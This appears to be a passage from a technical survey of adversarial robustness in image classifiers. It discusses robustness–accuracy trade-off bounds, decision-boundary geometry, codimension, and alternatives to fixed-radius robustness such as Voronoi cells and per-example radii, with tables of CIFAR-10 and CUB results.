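In the example with one disc, the best robust boundary lies exactly ε from the true one. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a general version for two classes. They compare the region that the Bayes classifier gives to one class with the region that the most robust classifier gives to it. Their measure is the *Hausdorff distance*, which is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, and for ε up to 1, this distance is at most

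C₁ × ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

C₀ × √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners

The constants C₀ and C₁ depend on the data but not on ε.

Their argument for the smooth case starts from a balance that holds at each point x of the best robust boundary. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the densities of the two classes, ν the direction that points straight out of the class 1 region, and κᵢ the curvatures of the boundary, which are positive where the region bulges outwards. Then

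ρ₁(x − εν) × product over i of (1 − κᵢε) = ρ₀(x + εν) × product over i of (1 + κᵢε)

Moving a small patch of the boundary outwards from the class 1 region makes the class 1 inputs at distance ε inside the boundary safe, but exposes the class 0 inputs at distance ε outside it. At the best position, the gain equals the loss. This comparison has to account for curvature, because the outer layer of a bulge is larger than the inner one.

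At the point of the robust region furthest outside the Bayes region, the boundary can't curve inwards much more than the Bayes boundary does, so by the balance ρ₁/ρ₀ is at least 1 minus a multiple of ε. But outside the Bayes region this ratio falls below 1 at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so that distance is at most a multiple of ε. This argument assumes that the robust boundary is smooth, which is not known in general. The full proof avoids the assumption by showing that cutting a ball out of any classifier that extends too far outside the Bayes region lowers its robust error.

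Morris and colleagues use a right-angled corner to show why √ε is probably the best possible bound there. Rounding the corner with a circle of radius r shortens the boundary by 0.43r, which lowers the robust error by about 0.43rε. It also mislabels the tip of the corner, but this adds error of only order r³, because the tip has an area of order r² and the probabilities of the two classes there differ only by order r. Minimising the total error in their example gives r ≈ 2.7√ε, which moves the tip back by about 1.1√ε. For ε = 0.01 that is 0.11, or eleven times ε. If labels near the corner were certain, mislabelling the tip would add error of order r², and the tip would move back only by order ε.

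The constants depend on the number of dimensions d. For a smooth boundary, C₁ grows in proportion to d, because the products have d − 1 factors. In 3,072 dimensions, if κᵢε is only 0.001 in every direction, the outer layer is about 465 times as large as the inner one. An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.999 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and rules out nothing. The new bound is much better, but if its constant is anywhere near 3,072, it is still of little use for images, since no two images are more than 1 apart in l_∞.

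The theorem also concerns a distribution that stays fixed as ε shrinks. In the striped example, the stripes get narrower as ε shrinks, so the theorem is consistent with the best robust classifier ignoring every stripe. For a classifier fitted to a finite sample, the bounds hold with high probability if the sample is large enough. Ignoring constants, corners require about ε^(−3d/2) examples, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

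### When a thin region is worth keeping

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure the cost in errors rather than distance. They define the *boundary susceptibility probability* of a classifier as the share of data points whose ball contains both of its labels. Unlike the boundary error behind TRADES, it includes points that the classifier already gets wrong. They prove that, for every classifier and every two-class distribution,

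(E + S)/2 ≤ robust error − Bayes error ≤ E + S

Here E is the classifier's ordinary error minus the Bayes error, and S is its susceptibility. On the number line where inputs are three times as dense below 0.50 as above it, the classifier with threshold 0.55 has E = 2.5% and S = 5%. The bounds are 3.75% and 7.5%, and the actual value is 5%.

They then ask how small the excess robust error can be for the hardest distribution in a large family. Two numbers describe the family. The smoothness β limits how sharply the probability of class 1 can change in its least smooth direction, and β = 1 allows a constant maximum slope. The margin exponent α limits how many inputs have nearly even odds, because the share of inputs whose probability is within t of 1/2 is at most a multiple of t^α. Even if the learner knows the distribution exactly, the excess for the hardest case is of order

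ε^( β(1+α)/(β+1) ) if αβ < 1

ε if αβ > 1

with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases where αβ = 1. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the exponent is 3/4, so a radius of 0.01 costs about 0.03.

The exponent comes from the choice between keeping and erasing thin regions. Suppose the probability of class 1 rises above 1/2 by about h^β on a strip of width h. A classifier that erases the strip, giving it the same label as its surroundings, makes extra ordinary errors of order h^(β+1). A classifier that keeps the strip has a decision boundary there, which exposes a fraction of the data of order ε to the adversary. Keeping the strip lowers robust error only if h is larger than about ε^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 this threshold is √ε, the same scale as at the corner, so at ε = 0.01 the best robust classifier can erase strips about ten times as wide as the adversary's reach.

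Zhang and colleagues also construct a classifier that reaches this rate from n examples, plus a statistical term of order

n^( −b(1+α)/(2b+d) )

where b is the harmonic mean of the smoothness in all directions. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, with b = 1 and α = 1/2, the term is 0.995, so the result promises nothing for a dataset like CIFAR-10.

Both 2026 results assume two classes whose probabilities change gradually across the boundary. They also assume that the data have positive density throughout the whole space (Morris and colleagues) or the whole cube (Zhang and colleagues). The tiny boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted around image classes indicate that photographs fill almost none of the cube. The theorems apply where classes meet in a region full of data, so they don't explain why networks fail on images that are far from any other class.

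### Decision boundaries that pass close to the data

However accurate a classifier is, its robust error is high if its decision boundary runs close to many data points. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) defines the *ε-core* of a decision region as the set of inputs whose whole ε-ball lies inside the region. It proves that a classifier's ordinary error and robust error add up to at least the share of data outside the cores. If error is measured as the share of wrong answers, the robust error alone is at least this large, because a ball in which the classifier assigns two different labels always contains a wrong one.

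A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have a boundary close to every image. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave an early example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Their images are square with one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixel values, but its boundary is only √d × a from each image in l_2 distance, where d is the number of pixels. For 100 by 100 images with a = 0.001, this distance is 0.1. Any vertical image is about 14 from any horizontal one, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest known image is robust up to a radius of about 7.

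No linear classifier that labels every image correctly has an average robustness above 0.1, because the classes are not linearly separable without the brightness difference. A more flexible classifier can use the direction of the line. On 2 by 2 images, Fawzi and colleagues found that a quadratic classifier's prediction changed only when the direction of the line visibly changed.

### Tilted boundaries

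A decision boundary can also lie close to the data when separating the classes doesn't require it. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) starts from the observation that images occupy a thin sheet in the input space. A boundary has to cross the sheet in the right place to separate the classes, but the data don't determine the angle of the crossing. If the boundary is almost parallel to the sheet, it separates the images correctly but passes just above or below them.

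They work this out for linear classifiers. Suppose a flat boundary separates the classes along a direction in which the data have variance v, and tilt it by an angle θ towards a direction in which they have a much smaller variance w. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary,

share of inputs that change label = arctan( √(w/v) × tan θ ) / π

Tilting the boundary by an angle θ toward a second direction, in which the data vary little, multiplies a typical input's distance to the boundary by about cos θ. If the data have variance v = 1 in the first direction and w = 10⁻⁶ in the second, a tilt of 81 degrees changes the label of 0.2% of inputs and cuts the distance to 16% of its original value. A tilt of 89 degrees changes the label of 1.8% of inputs and cuts the distance to 1.7%. If the data don't vary in the second direction, tilting changes no labels, so the perturbation an adversary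 needs can become arbitrarily small while accuracy stays the same.

Whether training produces such a tilt depends on regularisation, which penalises large weights. A strongly regularised linear support vector machine approaches the classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average image, while a weakly regularised one tilts towards low-variance directions to fit noise in its training data. When Tanay and Griffin varied the amount of regularisation, the strength of the adversarial examples changed too, which is evidence that the tilt causes adversarial examples in linear classifiers.

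Tilting remains a hypothesis for deep networks, and it isn't always a defect. Prach and Lampert found that networks can classify images accurately from low-variance directions alone, so some of the tilt in a real network probably improves its accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Directions that lead away from the data

A thin sheet of data has many directions leading off it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) calls their number the *codimension*, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the sheet. A robust classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around each sheet, and the tube has the full dimension of the input space. A classifier can therefore label every point on the sheets correctly and still be wrong in most of the tube.

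One experiment tested the effect of codimension on robustness by varying the codimension alone. The data were two circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, one for each class, with 1,000 training points on each. The experiment raised the codimension by adding up to 500 input values that were always zero. The circles stayed the same distance apart, and any network could ignore the extra values, but ordinarily trained networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. Since nothing else changed, the extra dimensions caused the loss of robustness in these networks.

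A likely reason is that a first-layer weight gets no training signal if its input is always zero, so it keeps its random starting value. An adversary who changes many such inputs at once can add up their effects. Photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the effect should be weaker for them.

The same experiment gives weaker evidence about the direction of attacks. At codimension 1, 88% of the perturbations lay within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the circle, and at codimension 500, 93% did. But in 501 dimensions, over 99.9% of random directions would also be that close to perpendicular. The result at codimension 1 is more informative, because chance would give 11%. There, however, the perpendicular direction leads to the other circle, so those perturbations stay in the plane of the data.

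Adversarial training didn't solve the problem. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two flat squares, 2 apart, as the classes and adversarially trained networks on a grid of 450 points with balls of radius 1. The balls cover the squares completely, but they cover less than 30% of the tube around the squares at codimension 10 and less than 1% at codimension 500, so training leaves most of the tube unconstrained. Adversarial examples were still easy to find at radii below 1, and became easier to find as codimension grew. With 6,498 training points the networks were more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

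Codimension may also help explain why the networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained on larger photographs were easier to fool. Enlarging an image adds far more pixel values than ways in which images differ, which raises the codimension. Their experiment also changed the amount of visible detail, so it can't separate the two effects.

Measurements of trained networks are consistent with many vulnerable directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the closest point on the decision boundary, then for the closest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly from one direction to the next, by smaller and smaller amounts. In random directions between these 50, the boundary was usually not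 much further away. For an ordinary network, the perturbations became visible to people only after the fiftieth direction.

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. The networks compared had the same architecture, so the difference in training caused the change. The training method mattered more than the architecture or test accuracy. Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 input dimensions, and the search gives only upper limits on the distances to the boundary.

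### Robustness in one norm at the expense of another

The best position for a boundary depends on how you measure distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with concentric spheres, one per class. With the radii from the previous section, 1 and 1.3, the most robust classifier in the l_2 norm has its threshold at radius 1.15. In the l_∞ norm, the points halfway between the classes form a different surface, which in 3,072 dimensions passes within an l_2 distance of 0.014 of the inner sphere's north pole. A classifier with this surface as its boundary would fail under an l_2 attack a tenth as large as the first classifier can withstand.

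Their example doesn't prove their conclusion that no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in every norm. The sphere of radius 1.15 also withstands every l_∞ change smaller than 0.0027, and no boundary can guarantee more, because 0.0027 is half the smallest l_∞ distance between the classes. At the inner sphere's north pole, the sphere of radius 1.15 allows an l_∞ change of 0.010, while the halfway surface allows 0.007. The example does show that training for one norm can lead to a boundary that is poor in another, even when a boundary that is good in both exists.

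A network trained to resist attacks in one norm can remain vulnerable to attacks in another. Schott and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against l_∞ attacks, and its accuracy fell to 35% under l_2 attacks and to zero under l_0 attacks. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to the l_∞ norm, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, who cite the test, argue that the network did what it was trained to do.

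### The size of a network's class regions

Salvatore and colleagues study the whole region that a network assigns to a class instead of the boundary near one image. They define the region as all images to which the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. They sample it by starting from random noise, following the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clipping pixel values to the allowed range, and stopping when the probability passes 0.9.

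They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The *participation ratio* uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The participation ratio equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and it gives too low a figure when samples are scarce. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of the class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the class region and about 20 for the photographs.

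Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions fills the image space so thoroughly that every image lies close to it. They make this precise for an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre in a cube of D dimensions. The expected squared l_2 distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + ( the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6. The second term is the distance by which the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With radii drawn between 6 and 30, R is about 19. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is then at a squared distance of about 509, or a distance of 23.

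For a full 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11, or a distance of 3.3, while Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 50, or a distance of 7.1. In this model, a higher dimension shortens the distance, but even 3.3 is more than six times the usual l_2 radius of 0.5. The model alone therefore doesn't account for adversarial examples at benchmark radii.

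The idea was then tested on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. If it is right, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension that lie further from random images. Both predictions held. The dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the squared distance from noise to the region rose from almost zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the regions with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

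This is a correlation. Nobody trained the 18 networks to have low-dimensional regions, and adversarial training could have changed the dimension and the robustness separately.

The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change moves the noise into the class region, and the samples are still almost pure noise. A robust network requires a larger change, which leaves more structure in the samples. The dimension then partly measures how easy the network is to fool.

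An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, supports this reading. The regions for a nonsense string and for "a photo of a bedroom" had almost the same dimension, more than 135,000 out of 150,528. The threshold of 0.9 may also matter, because robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 0.6 to 0.7 on test images. The images that pass the threshold are therefore more extreme for robust networks than for ordinary ones.

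The comparison with photographs is also uneven because the figures of 10 and 20 describe only the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of the set of all images that people call cats. That larger set extends in all 3,072 directions, since people would still recognise a cat photograph after faint noise in every pixel.

A network can also be considerably robust even when its class regions have a high dimension. One of the 18 networks has a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its region for frogs has a participation ratio of 3,016, almost the same as an ordinary network's. A stronger test would be to lower the dimension of a network's class regions directly, without adversarial training, and see whether its robust accuracy rises.

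## Definitions of robustness that follow the class boundary

A fixed radius can be too large for data points near a class boundary and too small for points far from one. Since 2019, researchers have proposed definitions in which the region varies from point to point. The table compares them on the number line from earlier, where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true class changes from A to B at 0.50. The sample has class A points at 0.10 and 0.48 and a class B point at 0.52. For each point, the table shows the region where each definition requires a classifier to predict that point's label.

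| Definition | A at 0.10 | A at 0.48 | B at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ball of radius 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Voronoi cell | 0 to 0.31 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Voronoi cell capped at 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.57 |
| Ball of half the distance to the other class | 0 to 0.31 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

The fixed balls around 0.48 and 0.52 overlap, so no classifier is robust at both points. The other regions of A and B meet only at 0.50, and the true classifier satisfies the robustness requirement on them everywhere else.

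### Voronoi cells

The *Voronoi cell* of a data point x contains every input that is at least as close to x as to any other data point z:

Vor(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ for every other data point z }

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, let the adversary in adversarial training move anywhere in this cell instead of in a ball. In practice they compare x only with the ten nearest images of each other class, since there is no reason to keep the adversary away from other images of the same class. The table uses the same comparison. The attack follows the gradient in small steps and stops when the next step would leave the cell.

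Unlike the balls in the experiment with two flat squares, Voronoi cells leave no gaps. With 500 extra dimensions, training on cells instead of balls raised accuracy, averaged over a range of attack radii, from 0.87 to 0.92.

On MNIST, a network trained this way kept 76.3% accuracy at an l_∞ radius of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of training had the same average accuracy over all radii, 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on unperturbed images. These figures are probably too high, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two fairly weak attacks.

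The MNIST result may not be a gain either. At that radius, people relabelled 88% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. If that percentage and the MNIST result both held for the whole test set, then for at least 64% of digits the Voronoi network would keep the original label on an altered image that people had relabelled.

This happens because a cell depends on which points are in the sample. If the A at 0.48 were missing, the cell of the B at 0.52 would reach down to 0.31, and the true classifier would fail between 0.31 and 0.50 because it answers A there. The fixed ball would also require wrong answers, but only between 0.47 and 0.50.

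Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, limit this damage by allowing only inputs that are in the data point's cell and within ε of the point. They leave out the cell's edge, so no input belongs to two regions. They propose this for scoring classifiers rather than training them. If ε is less than half the smallest distance between data points, the score equals ordinary robust accuracy. If cells are drawn against other classes only, the two are also equal for the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, because balls of different classes don't overlap at that radius.

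The definition therefore matters only at larger radii. Kim and colleagues prove that as ε grows without limit, the only classifier with a perfect score on a dataset is the nearest-neighbour classifier, apart from ties. But with l_∞ distance, that classifier was wrong on most new CIFAR-10 images in a test by Park and colleagues.

### Accuracy first, then robustness

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, draw the cells against the whole distribution instead of a sample. For two classes, let S₊ be the inputs in the support for which the positive class is at least as likely as the negative one, and S₋ the rest of the support. Their *neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier* is

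g(x) = positive if x is at least as close to S₊ as to S₋, and negative otherwise

The classifier g agrees with the Bayes classifier on inputs that can occur, so no classifier is more accurate. On any other input, it predicts the same label as on the nearest input that can occur. The region around a data point x contains every x′ that is closer to x than to any input whose most likely label is different or tied. If the two labels of x are equally likely, the region contains only x. Defining the regions this way makes the robust accuracy of g equal to the Bayes classifier's ordinary accuracy, so there is no trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

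If A fills the line from 0 to 0.48 and B fills it from 0.52 to 1, the regions are the Voronoi cells in the table. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also state that no equally accurate classifier can have a strictly larger region at every point. This claim requires a gap between the classes. If A and B touch at 0.50, the region around 0.48 stops at 0.49, but the true classifier assigns A to every point up to 0.50. Every other region also stops short of 0.50, so all the regions could be larger without reducing accuracy.

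This definition depends on the support of the distribution, which nobody knows for real data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri write that the regions are "not computable in practice" and study which learning methods approach g as the number of examples n grows. A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest examples approaches the Bayes classifier's accuracy if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. To also approach g, k must grow faster than log n, because the classifier must be right at every input in a region. Methods that divide the space into boxes and take a vote in each can fail to approach g, because there is no basis for labeling a box without data.

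They tested this on artificial data, two-dimensional circles with 20% of the labels flipped, where they could approximate the regions. One method that meets their conditions approached the best possible accuracy of 80% in scaled-down versions of the regions. Another method, chosen because it violates the conditions, also had good ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy got worse as the regions grew. Each measurement used only 20 test points in each of three trials, and the experiment doesn't show how many examples would be needed for images.

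### A radius for each example

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently proposed a similar classifier and use it to set a ball for each point. A classifier h fails at x if it mislabels x, or if its answer changes inside the largest ball around x in which the Bayes classifier's answer is constant. Since this also requires the Bayes classifier, they offer a version for datasets:

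radius at x = c × (distance from x to the nearest data point of another class)

With c at most 1/2, balls of different classes never overlap. For example, a dataset could have two points of opposite classes at heights 0.9 and 1.1 on the left, and two more at heights 0.9 and 2 on the right. The left pair limits any fixed radius to 0.1, so a flat boundary at height 1 counts as perfectly robust, although it passes within 0.1 of the lower point on the right. With c = 1/2, both points on the right get a radius of 0.55, half the distance between them, which forces the boundary away from them.

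Adversarial training with per-example radii came earlier, but it based the radii on the network's predictions. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) train for a few rounds at a uniform radius, then attack each training image at a slightly larger one. If the network still gives the right label, the image keeps the larger radius. If not, they try the old radius, and reduce it if the network gives the wrong label at that radius too.

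| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed radius | 83.20% | 42.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Per-example radii | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Fixed radius | 86.85% | 44.84% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Per-example radii | 91.34% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed radius | 55.11% | 19.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Per-example radii | 63.90% | 17.11% |

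ResNet-18 is a small network and WideResNet is a larger one. Ordinary accuracy rose by 4 to 9 points, and robust accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the gain to overlap between balls of radius 8/255 around images of different classes. The distances measured by Yang and colleagues contradict this for the images in the dataset. Balaji and colleagues' example, a deer within 8/255 of a bird, is not in the training set. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a survey, makes the same objection to adaptive radii in general, and takes the separation between classes as a sign that good boundaries exist but training fails to find them.

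The method also sets each radius without using the true class boundary. If the network's decision boundary is at 0.485, the radius at 0.48 shrinks to 0.005 and the radius at 0.52 grows to 0.035. The network then meets the training objective, although it misclassifies every A between 0.485 and 0.50 as B. An image gets a small radius because a small perturbation changes the network's prediction, whether or not people would see a different class nearby.

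Another adaptive method, by Ding and colleagues, trains on each image at the smallest radius that fools the network. They reported 47.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44% with AutoAttack. That is below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained at a fixed radius and also had higher ordinary accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) draws the same conclusion about Ding and colleagues' method, and instead sets radii by a fixed formula that gives larger radii to images that are harder to attack. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) enlarged the training radius for all images by 10% and 20% and found only marginal gains in robustness.

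### Training with the self-consistent error

The self-consistent error of Pang and colleagues uses the true class probabilities at the perturbed input, so the points 0.48 and 0.52 do not conflict at any radius. Training on this error directly requires knowing how those probabilities change from one input to the next, and the group's estimates of that change were too noisy to use.

This is why they train on the standard error with the squared l_2 distance instead. With C defined as before, they prove that

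| self-consistent error − C | ≤ √( standard error with squared distance )

The self-consistent error on the left uses the plain l_2 distance. Plain distances would fit the theory more directly, but training with them worked poorly. A small network trained with the plain l_2 distance had almost five points lower ordinary accuracy than one trained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Besides the gains with TRADES described earlier, the squared error raised the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 48.39% to 49.41%, while accuracy without attack fell from 82.46% to 82.13%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where a large network's accuracy without attack rose from 60.46% to 65.56% and its robust accuracy fell from 33.49% to 33.05%. With a higher weight on the robust term of TRADES, the network reached 63.99% accuracy without attack and 33.65% robust accuracy.

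That weight explains some of the gains. When Pang and colleagues lowered it from 6 to 2 on CIFAR-10 and kept the squared error, ordinary accuracy rose from 86.64% to 89.28%, and robust accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.1%. The substitute also brings back the conflict that the self-consistent error removes, because it still trains the network to predict the centre's label throughout the ball. An input between 0.48 and 0.52 therefore has target label A in one point's ball and B in the other's.

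### Protecting the parts that people look at

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, vary the region by pixel. A map M marks the values in each image that matter for its class with 1 and the others with 0. During training, the adversary's change δ becomes

δ′ = δ × (1 − M)

so that the marked values stay as they are. For photographs of 200 bird species (CUB), the maps come from people's outlines of the birds. The alternative is a map from an adversarially trained network, which marks the smallest set of values that accounts for half of the total size of its gradient.

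An input on the number line is a single value. If the map marks that value, training requires the right label only at the points 0.48 and 0.52. Otherwise, it requires the right label throughout the fixed ball around each point. For images, the conflict between two neighbours disappears if they differ mainly in marked values.

Redgrave and Czajka trained at radius 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack, which could change every value.

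| Dataset and network | Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Network's maps | 82.3% | 72.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard adversarial | 83.9% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Network's maps | 86.1% | 75.7% | 36.5% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
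| CUB, ResNet-50 | People's maps | 52.3% | 33.7% | 5.0% |
| CUB, ResNet-50 | Network's maps | 57.2% | 31.7% | 1.6% |

Ordinary accuracy rose in every case, but the larger CIFAR-10 network lost nine points of robust accuracy at 8/255. On the bird dataset, people's maps gave lower ordinary accuracy but higher robust accuracy than the network's maps. The network's maps often included background, such as a hummingbird feeder, which helps predict the species in this dataset.

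The gains may come more from the smaller perturbations than from which pixels the map protects. A rival method does the opposite and restricts how much the *unimportant* pixels can change. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it reached 34.9% at 8/255, almost the same as the 35.1% in the table. The standard baseline of 28.4% is also weak, well below the score of Mądry and colleagues' larger network.

### Leaving out images whose label has changed

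A benchmark could keep the fixed ball but exclude perturbed images that no longer show the original class. The A at 0.48 would then count as robust if the classifier outputs A everywhere from 0.43 up to 0.50. Bartoldson and colleagues used human raters to identify the images to exclude, but the raters would have to judge new images for each new network.

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried to avoid using raters. They divide the ball around an image into inputs that people would label the same as the image and inputs that people would label differently. An ideal classifier keeps its label on the first set, changes it as people would on the second, and may give any label where people see no clear class. This definition is exact-in-the-ball robustness with an exception for unclear images.

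They apply it on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they accept that some labels change. Ordinary adversarial training works poorly at that radius. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the accuracy of TRADES from 80.53% to 75.30% on unperturbed images, and from 19.27% to 10.10% under a strong attack at 16/255. Their own method uses the network's prediction on a strongly perturbed image as a stand-in for what people see, and trains the network towards a mixture of that prediction and its prediction on the original image. They report better results than earlier methods at both radii.

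For testing at 16/255, they use attacks that don't follow the network's gradient, since gradient attacks on robust networks tend to produce images of another class. TRADES trained at 8/255 had 27.82% accuracy under one of these, Square Attack, which is 8.6 points higher than under the strong gradient attack. Some of the difference may come from images whose true class the gradient attack changed. The rest would be failures that Square Attack missed because it is weaker, and the test doesn't separate the two.

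### What a wrong boundary can hide

All of these definitions depend on an estimate of where the true label changes. Voronoi cells and half-distance balls take it from the nearest known images, Balaji and colleagues and Addepalli and colleagues from a network, and Bartoldson and colleagues from raters. When the estimate is wrong, some of the classifier's errors can go uncounted. For example, if one cat photograph is mislabelled "dog", the regions around nearby cat photographs shrink, and adversarial examples outside the smaller regions no longer count against the classifier.

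Kim and colleagues point out that when a model is used in place of the Bayes classifier, the meaning of robustness depends on which model is chosen. They cite *Sensible Adversarial Learning* by Kim and Wang as an example. It reported 57.23% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 34.22% for the same method. Both figures are for the ordinary ball of radius 8/255, so the overestimate came from a weak attack, not from a new definition of robustness. Croce and Hein could find it because the score covered a set of inputs that anyone can search. If the score had covered only inputs selected using a reference model, other researchers would have had to argue about that model first.

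### The case for the fixed ball

The fixed ball is easy to check from the label of the centre alone, and it also makes results comparable. Two groups that attack the same network search the same set of inputs, and scores for different networks refer to the same task. This is why researchers could re-evaluate dozens of defences with one standard attack in 2020, and why people outside the field still use it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack in l_∞ balls, and cites AutoAttack's fixed settings and variety of attacks as reasons for its popularity.

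The ball is also safe if the radius is small enough. Chowdhury and Urner prove that if a share s of the data lies within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier at radius r has an ordinary error at most s above the Bayes error. They also show that for some distributions, a radius slightly above the safe one makes the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree on half of the data. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is well below the safe limit for the images in the dataset, but the horses that turned into dogs show that this doesn't hold for every possible image.

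Balaji and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Redgrave and Czajka all change what the network trains on, but they still report accuracy within balls of fixed radius.

Testing at several fixed radii also addresses part of the original complaint. On ImageNet, the network that Balaji and colleagues trained with per-example radii scored 61.5% at 4/255, against 50.9% for one trained at a fixed 16/255. At 16/255 it scored lower, 22.7% against 35.8%. Testing at a single radius would have shown only one of these results. Testing at several shows how far each image can be perturbed before the network mislabels it, which is what per-example radii try to capture, without requiring a decision about where the class boundary is.
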